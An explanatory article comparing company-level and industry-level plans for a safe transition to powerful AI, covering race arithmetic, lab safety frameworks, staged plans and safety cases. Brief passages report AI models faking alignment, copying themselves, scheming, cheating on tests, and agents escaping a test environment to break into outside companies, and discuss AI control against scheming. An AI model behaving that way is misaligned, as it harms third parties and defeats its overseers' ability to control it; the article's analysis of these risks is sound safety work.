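# From one company's safety choices to a safe transition: company-level and industry-level plans for powerful AI

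## What company-level and industry-level action mean

Plans for a safe transition to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) differ mainly in who has to act. In a company-level plan, one careful company builds advanced AI safely, and either does so before anyone else or sets an example that rivals follow. An industry-level plan starts from the view that no company can make the world safe by itself, so most developers, or governments, have to act together. Supporters of the two approaches often agree about the dangers and even the precautions, but disagree about how much one developer's conduct can do for everyone else.

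The transition is the period between today's AI and a world that has both AI far more capable than people and stable arrangements for living with it. Developers also use the word. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its AI model Claude, says the company's mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

Three kinds of catastrophe dominate the discussion: loss of control, misuse and seizure of power. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists worrying signs that include models faking agreement with their trainers' aims and models copying themselves without anyone intending it. Misuse means that a person or group uses an obedient system to do harm, such as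 mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to gain power that no one else can check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers think the first state or other developer to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, could take over the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems.

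A frontier company develops AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2025, Felstead listed the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list is only a rough guide to which companies are at the frontier, since all six are American and it doesn't cover developers in other countries.

An AI company's safety plan contains a theory of change, which is a stated account of how an action should lead to the intended outcome. For example, a company might plan to publish its safety methods so that rivals adopt them and the next generation of models is safer everywhere. The company controls whether it publishes, but not whether rivals adopt the methods or whether adopting them makes the models safer.

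Much of the argument about those links concerns the safety tax and the lead. The safety tax is the extra time, extra money or lost capability that comes with building AI more safely. The lead is how many months a developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose the safe version of a system takes two months longer to build than an unsafe one. A company with a six-month lead can build the safe version and still finish first, but a company with a three-week lead can't unless its rival also builds a safe version.

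Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed what a company may give up by developing AI responsibly. It spends money on testing and on research into social effects. It may accept worse performance, as when a carmaker limits the speed of a self-driving car, or refuse to build a lucrative product, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. It may also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce hardware, data and talent, and customers who find it hard to switch. They concede that these advantages don't always exist. A latecomer can use the first company's research for free and enter a market that it understands better. Where the benefits of arriving late outweigh those of being first, a company has less reason to trade safety for speed. Their analysis assumes that being first matters at least moderately, which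 they describe as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Who has to act

Company-level action is a safety choice that one company can make and carry out alone. Anthropic, for instance, plans to log all critical AI-development activity inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It can do this without its rivals' agreement or knowledge.

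Industry-level action works only if most or all frontier companies take part, whether by agreement, shared standard or law. Felstead gives the example of a joint promise to pause development whenever a model breaches certain safety thresholds. If one company keeps the promise while its competitors ignore it, only that company pauses. Some actions fall between the company and industry levels. Two companies can begin testing each other's models without waiting for the rest, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 pilot, but those tests provide no information about other developers' models.

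Governments can compel companies to act. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report on them. Such a law can produce industry-level action without relying on each company's goodwill, but only as far as the government's authority reaches.

### How the risks of several companies combine

In an ordinary industry, a company that makes a dangerous product loses customers and pays damages. Those pressures weaken when the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled over 8,000 vehicles that might have had faulty brake calipers. A car that fails to stop can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as its owner. The most dangerous AI systems could harm everyone, including other AI companies. In *Strategic Preemption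 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks, every player bears the resulting catastrophe, whether it wins or loses. A company that does everything right can therefore still suffer from a catastrophe that another company causes.

How much of the danger any one company controls depends on how the separate risks combine, and they could combine in at least three ways.

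Every developer may add risk. Each frontier company is then a separate source of danger, and the world has to survive all of them.

Sometimes the outcome depends on the least careful developer. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so four well-guarded models won't stop them if a fifth will help.

Alternatively, if one company is the first to build a system powerful enough to settle the future, the outcome for everyone depends on how safe that system is, and the other companies' precautions no longer matter.

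In a hypothetical example, five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the transition. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9^5, or 59%. If one company cuts its risk from 10% to 1%, that chance rises to 65%. Eliminating that company's risk entirely would raise the figure only to 66%, because the other four companies' risks would remain. If all five instead halve their risks to 5% each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 77%.

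If instead only the leader's system matters, and the leader makes the same cut from 10% to 1%, the figure rises from 90% to 99%.

| Chance that the world escapes | Every developer adds risk | Least careful developer decides | First to succeed decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five companies at 10% | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| The leader cuts its risk to 1% | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| All five halve their risk to 5% | 77% | 95% | 95% |

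A tenfold improvement at one company beats a twofold improvement at all five only in the last column. Much of the dispute between supporters of company-level and industry-level plans is about which column describes the world, though they don't always put it that way.

The 99% also holds only if the careful company is still the leader when it matters. If the safety tax drops it to second place behind a rival at 10%, the figure goes back to 90%. If each of the five companies is equally likely to finish first, the figure is about 92%.

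Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a well-known model of this situation, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Companies differ in capability, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The highest resulting score wins the race, and the winner's safety level alone is the probability of avoiding disaster. Write S for the average of that probability and n for the number of companies. With the value of a safe victory set at 1, a company's expected payoff is

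S/n + (1 − e) × S × (n − 1)/n.

The first term covers the races the company wins and the second the races it loses. Enmity, e, is how much a company minds a rival's victory. At e = 0, the company values a safe outcome equally whoever wins, so the formula reduces to S and the company has no reason to cut corners. At e = 1, it values only its own victory, and with five companies the payoff falls to S/5. A company in that position is tempted to reduce its safety a little to get ahead, which tempts the others to do the same. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as companies that all invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay about the same.

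"First to succeed decides" holds only if the race has a finish line, or if one developer can gain a lead too large for anyone to close. Rendall and colleagues take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, which yields better systems, until one developer has a decisive advantage. They also report the contrary view that espionage would soon wipe out any such advantage. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definitive endpoint speculative and thought AI might turn into a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, no single victory would end the danger, and each new developer at the frontier would add to it.

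*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written after the calls that September to slow the growth of frontier capabilities, combines elements of several cases. In its model of two firms, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger appears once frontier capabilities move ahead of that research. The hazard grows with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Different kinds of catastrophe may fit different columns. Misuse looks most like the case where the least careful developer determines the outcome, because attackers can choose which company's system to use. Seizure of power fits the case where the first developer to succeed determines the outcome. Loss of control could fit either case, depending on whether a single escaped system is enough to cause a catastrophe or whether other companies' systems could help contain it. Two people may therefore both reason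 correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the value of one careful company, if one is mostly worried about bioterrorism and the other about a runaway superintelligence.

The example assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which is surely false. Companies train similar systems by similar methods, so a flaw in a shared method could turn up in all of them. At the extreme, five companies that each have a 10% chance of failing either all fail or all succeed, and the chance that none fails is 90%, compared with 59% if the risks were independent. In that case, a company that fixes the flaw only for itself does not make the world safer, because the flaw could still make the other four fail. The risk falls when the fix spreads to them. Hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that competes well on safety pushes its rivals to become safer, depend on this kind of spread.

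### Two founding statements

OpenAI described the problem early, in its 2018 charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

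The clause is unusual for a company-level action because it would have OpenAI stop competing and put its resources behind the leading project. It makes most sense if the first developer to succeed decides the outcome for everyone. It also left OpenAI to judge which rivals were value-aligned and how close they were to succeeding. The same charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

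On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that it does not mention stepping aside. The omission falls short of a withdrawal, and the charter, including its clause on stepping aside, remained on the company's website into June. But in its public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work. Those principles lean toward industry-level and government action. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not specify what would trigger such a period.

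Anthropic started from a different argument, that careful developers should be at the frontier themselves. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the research case. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. The company acknowledged that safety-minded work at the frontier might speed up the technology it feared. It said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, delaying its public release until the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

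*Claude's Constitution* puts the strategic case more briefly, as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The argument depends heavily on that condition, so someone who thinks that Anthropic's presence brings powerful AI appreciably closer, or that governments could still stop it, has no reason to accept the bet on those terms.

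In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak found no explanation of how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies or why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also found no discussion of the financial incentives pushing Anthropic itself to accelerate. The objection is sound, because without an explanation of Anthropic's effect on other companies, the theory of change covers only its own models. The essay does partly answer the objection for the worst case. If safety proves close to unsolvable, Anthropic saw its role as gathering evidence of this and warning the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

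By 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing a model. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on security. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the earlier policy had presented some of the industry-wide measures as commitments Anthropic would meet unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had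 not yet arisen. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument because it was loosening its own commitments, but the arithmetic of the five companies supports the argument wherever one developer's restraint does not reduce the risks from the others.

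## Writing a plan as stages and finding the weakest one

The plans in OpenAI's 2018 charter and Anthropic's 2023 essay both depend on what other people do. A reader can check such a plan by writing it as a series of stages and recording, for each one, who has to act, what event ends it, and what it assumes about everyone else.

One way to find the stages is to start from success and work backwards. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. They mostly talked about technical solutions, a safety mindset spreading through AI research, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. McLean warned that his sample wasn't representative, and the answers are more useful as raw material for a plan than as a plan. Regulation,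 for example, has at least two prerequisites: legislators who take the danger seriously and tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

Vague links need rewriting until they are specific enough to be proven false. "Other companies will follow our example" might become "Within a year of our publishing a test for biological-weapons risk, four of our five main rivals run it before every release and hold back any model that fails." The new version has named actors and a deadline. It also shows that rivals have to both run the test and accept delays when a model fails it.

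### Plans that name their stages

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) sets out one of the fullest staged plans. The deployment problem is the question of how and when to build and release powerful AI when nobody knows how safe it will be or how close others are to releasing their own. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but one that moves too slowly may let a less careful developer release powerful AI first.

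The plan has two imaginary actors. Magma is a major AI company that could develop transformative AI within a year. IAIA is an organization that tracks such projects and tries to stop dangerous ones, and it could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency.

In phase 1, Magma tries to produce a system that is transformative and reliably aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. Meanwhile, Magma protects its models from theft, explores deals with other companies (including mergers), and publishes evidence about the risks and about which safety methods work. It has to be selective about what it shares. Warning even careless developers about a common security hole is helpful, but giving them a copy of a powerful, unaligned model would let them cause a disaster with little further work. IAIA monitors companies and encourages good security.

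Phase 2 begins once Magma has its aligned system and ends when there is very little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. Magma and IAIA use the new systems to strengthen the world's defenses. Magma also keeps improving the systems so they stay ahead of less safe rivals. Phase 3 has no fixed end. Its main dangers come from people who misuse obedient AI, including those who try to seize power with it.

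If these measures can't contain dangerous projects, IAIA can urge governments to suppress them by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. As a last resort, Karnofsky could imagine Magma taking a real risk with its own system because someone else's would be worse. He wanted a high bar for that decision, since any developer may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

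A lot of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Karnofsky gave Magma more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system. He also assumed that Magma and IAIA were both "good actors" and that each saw the other that way, which he called a relatively rosy setup. Six months is only the lead at the start, and Magma has to preserve some of it throughout phase 2. (Joshua Clymer has written a separate plan for an imaginary responsible developer that is also called Magma.)

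In *The Checklist*, Bowman (2024), who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, describes what the company, or a developer in a similar position, would have to accomplish for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. The first chapter covers preparation, which means keeping up with the frontier and making early transformative systems safe enough to use. In the second, those systems do the researchers' "homework", the harder safety work that people haven't finished. The third covers life afterwards.

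Critics objected that the plan depended most on its middle chapter but explained that chapter least, and that Bowman left some of the hardest questions to outside institutions without asking whether they could handle them. Both objections concern stages where it is unclear who would act. The plan is now a historical document, and its first stage now looks harder than it did. In 2025, Anthropic judged on its alignment research blog that researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know it if they did.

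Convergence Analysis, a research group, started with the endgame, the final position a plan aims for. It borrowed the military term "theory of victory" for a plan that combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should keep the risk of existential catastrophe from AI so low that the expected time to failure is hundreds or thousands of years, and it should leave humanity free to change its mind about the future. The strategy has to be plausible and include actions that someone can take, which rules out both persuading every company to stop voluntarily tomorrow and hoping for a lucky technical barrier. The group applied the same standard to nuclear weapons and concluded that the world still hasn't reached such an endgame, because mutual deterrence depends on governments behaving rationally.

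It then considered three endgames for AI. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop development beyond some threshold, and international institutions control access to computing power. This would need unprecedented coordination, and every participant would have a reason to cheat. Under an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one prevents anyone else from building a rival. That solves enforcement, but mistakes in the leviathan's design might be permanent, and nobody has settled who should build it. Under defensive acceleration, societies develop protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. Companies that follow profit won't reliably do this by themselves, and people can't always tell beforehand whether a technology will favor attackers or defenders.

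The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Its Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

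Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had earlier sorted Plans A to D by how much political will exists and how large a lead is available. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described the scenario's versions of these plans in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan A is a deal between the United States and China to share research, jointly control the supply of AI chips and audit all data centers. In Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer "burns" its lead by using the time to work on safety. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Mowshowitz thought the world was still mostly on this path. *AI 2040* also expresses sympathy for Plan S, a complete shutdown, but doesn't recommend it because it predicts that such an agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for.

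The letters are useful because they match plans to circumstances. A safety team at a leading company can't choose Plan A, since only governments can make that deal, but it can prepare for Plan C and support Plan A in the meantime.

Plan A assumes a lot about politics. It predicts that AI will dominate the 2028 American presidential election, with the hope that the winner will adopt the plan in 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that in the scenario, America makes only good choices while other countries behave naturally. The scenario ends when people hand control to AI systems they are fairly sure have human interests at heart. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review, notes that the plan seems to carefully avoid calling this handover wise.

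| Plan | Who acts | What ends each stage | What it assumes about everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's three phases | One leading company and a monitoring agency | Phase 1: a transformative, aligned system. Phase 2: very low risk from anyone's misaligned AI. Phase 3: open-ended | Rivals are at least six months behind; the agency is competent and well-meaning |
| *The Checklist* | Anthropic or a similar developer | Preparation: early transformative AI is safe to use. Homework: AI has done the harder safety research | Outside institutions can handle the questions left to them |
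| Moratorium (Convergence Analysis) | Governments | Working controls on computing power, then an indefinite halt | Every capable actor complies |
| AI leviathan (Convergence Analysis) | The first developer to succeed, or a coalition | One controlled system can stop all rivals | Others consent or can't resist |
| Defensive acceleration (Convergence Analysis) | Governments and developers | Defense stays ahead of attack | Companies respond to incentives to build defenses first |
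| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | American and Chinese governments | A verified deal, then a handover to trusted AI around 2040 | Neither side cheats enough to matter |
| Plan B | The American government | Sabotage has bought enough time | Rivals don't answer with war |
| Plan C | The leading developer | Safety work is done before the lead runs out | Rivals don't catch up sooner |
| Plan D | Competing developers | Someone builds superintelligence | Nobody else will slow down |
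| Plan S | Governments worldwide | Open-ended | The agreement lasts |

### Six stages from one company to the world

The plans start in different places, but together they cover six stages between one company's conduct and a safe transition.

1. Own development. The company has to show that its most capable system is safe enough to use, at a safety tax it can afford. If it repeatedly lowers its own standard to make a release date, this stage is failing.
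2. Rivals' response. Other developers learn what the careful company is doing and decide whether to speed up, slow down or ignore it. Karnofsky's plan mostly avoids this stage by giving Magma a lead.
3. Spread of practice. Most frontier companies adopt safeguards that work, including when the safeguards are expensive. Announcements are weak evidence here, and a delayed product is much better evidence.
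4. Common pace. Companies slow down together, so that no one loses its place by being careful. Failure may be hard to see, because a company can keep advancing internally while releasing nothing.
5. Binding rules. Governments make the safeguards compulsory, check compliance and impose penalties that a rich company would notice.
6. Protection against outsiders. Some developers will be beyond the reach of the rules or willing to break them, and society has to withstand what their systems can do. Karnofsky's phase 2 and defensive acceleration both belong here.

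The stages can happen in a different order. A government might pass a law before companies agree on anything, and work on society's defenses should begin long before the other stages are complete. Not all six stages are necessary on every view of the danger. If the first developer to succeed determines the outcome, a careful company with a secure lead mainly needs the first two stages and some assurance about how it will use its power. The later stages matter most if the outcome depends on the least careful developer.

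### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a company draws up a plan with four stages. It gives itself a 0.7 chance of making its own systems safe. If that succeeds, there is a 0.4 chance that rivals don't react by speeding up. If they don't, there is a 0.5 chance that they adopt the company's safeguards, and after that a 0.6 chance that governments turn the safeguards into rules that hold. All of these numbers are invented. The plan works only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the four:

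0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.084.

Three of the stages each have at least a 50% chance of success, but the plan as a whole has about an 11 in 12 chance of failing. The company has to decide where to put its effort.

| Change | Calculation | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.084 |
| Raise the weakest stage to 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.105 |
| Raise the strongest stage to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.096 |
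| Raise the strongest to 0.8, but lower the weakest to 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.084 |

A gain of 0.1 helps most at the weakest stage because it is a larger proportional increase there. Raising a stage from 0.4 to 0.5 multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising one from 0.7 to 0.8 multiplies it by about 1.14.

Whether the company should work on the weakest stage also depends on the resources required. In this example, the improvement at the weakest stage adds 0.021 to the total and the improvement at the strongest adds 0.012, so the first is the better choice only if it takes less than 1.75 times the resources. For a company with hundreds of engineers and no influence over its rivals, it may take far more than that. The company could then support someone better placed to act, such as a standards body or a government.

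The last row matters most for a frontier company. The company might raise the chance of making its own systems safe by training a larger model for its safety researchers to study. If rivals respond by speeding up, and this lowers the second stage's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.35, the whole benefit disappears. Any stronger reaction leaves the world worse off than if the company had done nothing. In either case, the company's own safety results would still look like progress.

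### Where the multiplication misleads

Each stage's probability should be conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, and a world where they have succeeded may be quite different from the present one. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to turn out alarmed or complacent about AI. If they are alarmed, each of four stages has a 0.9 chance of success; if they are complacent, each has a 0.3 chance. The plan's overall chance of success is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 33%. Multiplying the average chance for each stage, 0.6⁴, gives only 13% because it ignores that the stages tend to succeed or fail together. This connection also suggests directing effort differently, because anything that makes the alarmed world more likely improves the odds of all four stages at once.

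Alternative routes raise the overall chance of success. If the four-stage plan fails, governments might still impose an emergency halt after a frightening accident. If that route then has a 10% chance of saving the situation, the overall chance rises from 8.4% to about 18%. In this made-up case, more than half of the total comes from a route that wasn't in the original plan.

Some writers therefore prefer a set of helpful actions to a single chain of stages. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security, any of which could improve the odds without the others. This is a fair correction to a plan in which every stage must succeed, but the actions can still interfere with one another. For example, a successful careful project may intensify the race that standards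 were supposed to slow.

According to Zvi, Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute viewed Plan A similarly. He doubted that it would work as written but thought it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown. On that view, the plan's value depends partly on whether its participants would recognize failure and leave it in time. Greenblatt thought Plan A was unlikely to happen but defended it as fairly robust to partial implementation, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if other parts failed. A pass-or-fail chain doesn't represent that kind of partial success well.

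Long chains can also make almost anything look hopeless. Ten stages at 0.8 give 11%, while ten at 0.95 give 60%, and few people can reliably tell whether a political event has a probability of 0.8 or 0.95. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* used Donald Trump's first presidential campaign as its example. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages, put Trump's chance at each around 50%, and arrived at about 2% overall. By late March 2016, his chance on prediction markets was 75%, roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Those estimates might have sounded overconfident if someone had proposed them without a market price.

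*The multiple stage fallacy* distinguishes three mistakes. People don't update far enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage. And they favor middling probabilities, so a skeptic who keeps adding stages can push the overall probability toward zero. Multiplying the stages' probabilities is still exact when every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. People who don't break a plan into stages tend to make the opposite error and overestimate the chance that many things will all go right.

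*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that optimists can misuse the method too. Someone might list five ways the world could be saved, give each a 10% chance, treat them as independent and conclude that there is a 41% chance at least one works. If all five depend on governments noticing the danger in time, the true figure could be close to 10%.

Counting a plan's stages is also an unreliable way to judge it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls for plans that cover several possible futures before going into detail about any of them. Its best example is Barnett and Scher's comparison of four scenarios. Barnett and Scher favor an "off switch", a worldwide ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, followed if necessary by a halt. They say this scenario depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan that depends on one condition with a 10% chance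 of being met is less likely to succeed than a plan that depends on three conditions with a 70% chance each, which has a 34% chance overall.

Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to *AI 2040*, quoted by Zvi, was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". On reflection, he decided that the problem was hard and that this was still the best plan available. These judgments are compatible because a plan's low chance of success, when the chances of its stages are multiplied together, is a reason to drop it only if another plan has a higher chance.

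### The three-filters argument

Some advocates of an international ban on superintelligence argue that almost every plan fails at one of three filters, however carefully its stages are arranged. Their premise is that superintelligence would let whoever controls it overpower everyone else easily and permanently. Once states and companies understand this, each has to build it first or stop the others, which strengthens the temptation to cut corners on safety.

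The first filter is war between nuclear powers. A government that expects its rival to win permanent control has little to lose, so it may escalate from spying to sabotage to open attack.

The second is misaligned AI that kills everyone. Under competitive pressure, developers make systems only safe enough that people will use them. Software engineers will tolerate an AI that sometimes cheats on its tests if they usually catch it, but the same standard could be fatal once AI systems run AI research. Advocates of the argument don't expect safety research to close the gap. They think every advance in understanding AI also makes it more capable, and that capability improves faster because it is easier to measure.

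The third filter is permanent rule by whoever ends up with the system. Even if a responsible company solves alignment, its government could take over the project, a foreign government could steal it, or a ruthless executive could gain control. The company's good intentions would then no longer affect how the system is used.

A purely technical plan addresses only the second filter. A plan to put a responsible company in the lead does nothing about the first and may fail at the third. The advocates conclude that states must first understand the danger, then monitor one another closely enough for everyone to know that no one is building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar position on the second filter. It argues that a halt is the only acceptable way to reduce the risks of misalignment and AI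 takeover, but concedes that the political will for a halt doesn't yet exist.

Critics reply that a ban faces the same pressures. A single successful secret project would defeat it, and the first to build the technology would then be a group willing to defy international law. Defenders answer that governments aware of the stakes would hunt for such projects and treat them as a cause for war. Some defenders accept that enforcement would grow harder as more countries, and eventually private groups, became able to build the technology, but they think a ban could still delay it by decades.

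Some safety work probably doesn't speed up capabilities. Training models on human feedback did make them more useful as well as better behaved. But if researchers find the part of a model that holds its knowledge of bomb-making, they can try to remove it without having learned how to teach the model a new skill such as calculus.

Critics also question how large an advantage a takeover would need. The best American models are well ahead of the ones anyone can download, but keeping a lead of that size wouldn't let the United States take over China without heavy losses. A company might instead gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed. Defenders of the argument respond that the company would have to hide its lead, solve alignment, keep out every spy and be benevolent, all at once. Their response is another chain of stages, with the same kinds of weaknesses, and a ban would need a long chain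 too.

The three filters are more useful as a list of questions than as a proof. They are most damaging to plans that end with a well-behaved AI and don't cover who will control it, a gap that even detailed plans can have. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* said that it considers many scenarios but omits one in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader doubted that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands.

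## Making one company's own development safe enough

A company trying to keep its own development safe has five main decisions to make: how much of its lead to give up for safety, which safeguards to require as its models become more capable, whether to demand a safety argument before training as well as before release, who can stop a training run, and when it would pause alone. All five are company-level actions, although rivals' progress affects how much the company gives up by taking each one.

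### The choices a company controls

Routine safety work can use up a company's lead, just as a long pause in development can. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its AI systems has a computing overhead of about 20%. If that overhead fell on a ten-week training run and the company had no spare hardware, the run would take about twelve weeks. A developer three months ahead would keep most of its lead after one such run but lose it after six, unless its rivals took on the same overhead.

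A company usually sets out its required safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy that links them to levels of dangerous capability. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a review of its own framework, the 2023 original consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, for example, the company would have to add stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, rates models in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, using labels that include "high" and "critical".

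Checking a model just before release comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. One of the models involved was unreleased, so a release check could not have prevented the harm.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before employees start using a model that has been in research, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about a model's aims. It now trains frontier models without live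 internet access.

It is less clear who has the power to stop a run. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear whether either body sees every case. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first policy, but critics doubt that its board would overrule executives under commercial pressure. Outside assessors have begun to examine companies' work too, though Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fell short of the access Altman had pledged. An assessor who can publish criticism still can't halt a run, so a company also needs someone who has that authority and isn't responsible for the release date.

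### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, given how its developer will use it. For example, a company might argue that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because filters block dangerous answers, or because staff would notice repeated attempts in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an auditor can challenge any of them. The developer has the burden of proof, and an ordinary test that finds no problem doesn't meet it, because the test may have been too weak to find one.

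Aviation and nuclear power already use arguments of this kind. OpenAI treats them as an "aspirational north star" but concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI, where each new level of capability brings behavior nobody planned.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that companies would manage to make high-assurance safety cases in time for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything they can do remotely. If companies built and used such AI within four years, he gave them less than a 20% chance of succeeding. His standard was that the chance of a company's AI causing an existential catastrophe should be below about 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime. He also thought that no company was likely to refrain from building such AI just because it couldn't make the safety case.

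Theft is one obstacle. Greenblatt thought a convincing case would very likely require protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The research institute RAND calls this security level SL5. Anthropic pointed out that RAND considers it "currently not possible".

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model behaves well to gain trust while secretly pursuing other aims. Greenblatt considered a favorable scenario, about 15% likely, in which the model's design, its behavior and experiments on deliberately flawed models all looked reassuring. Even then, he would have put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk about twelvefold.

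Some of that reduction might come from AI control, a set of measures meant to prevent harm even if a model is scheming. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that control couldn't provide a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it couldn't provide a fourfold reduction under the same condition.

These numbers are one researcher's judgments, and he expected them to depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. But the argument doesn't require scheming to be likely. Even if there were an 80% chance that scheming never becomes a problem, a company might have no way to show that it won't, because the available evidence might look much the same either way.

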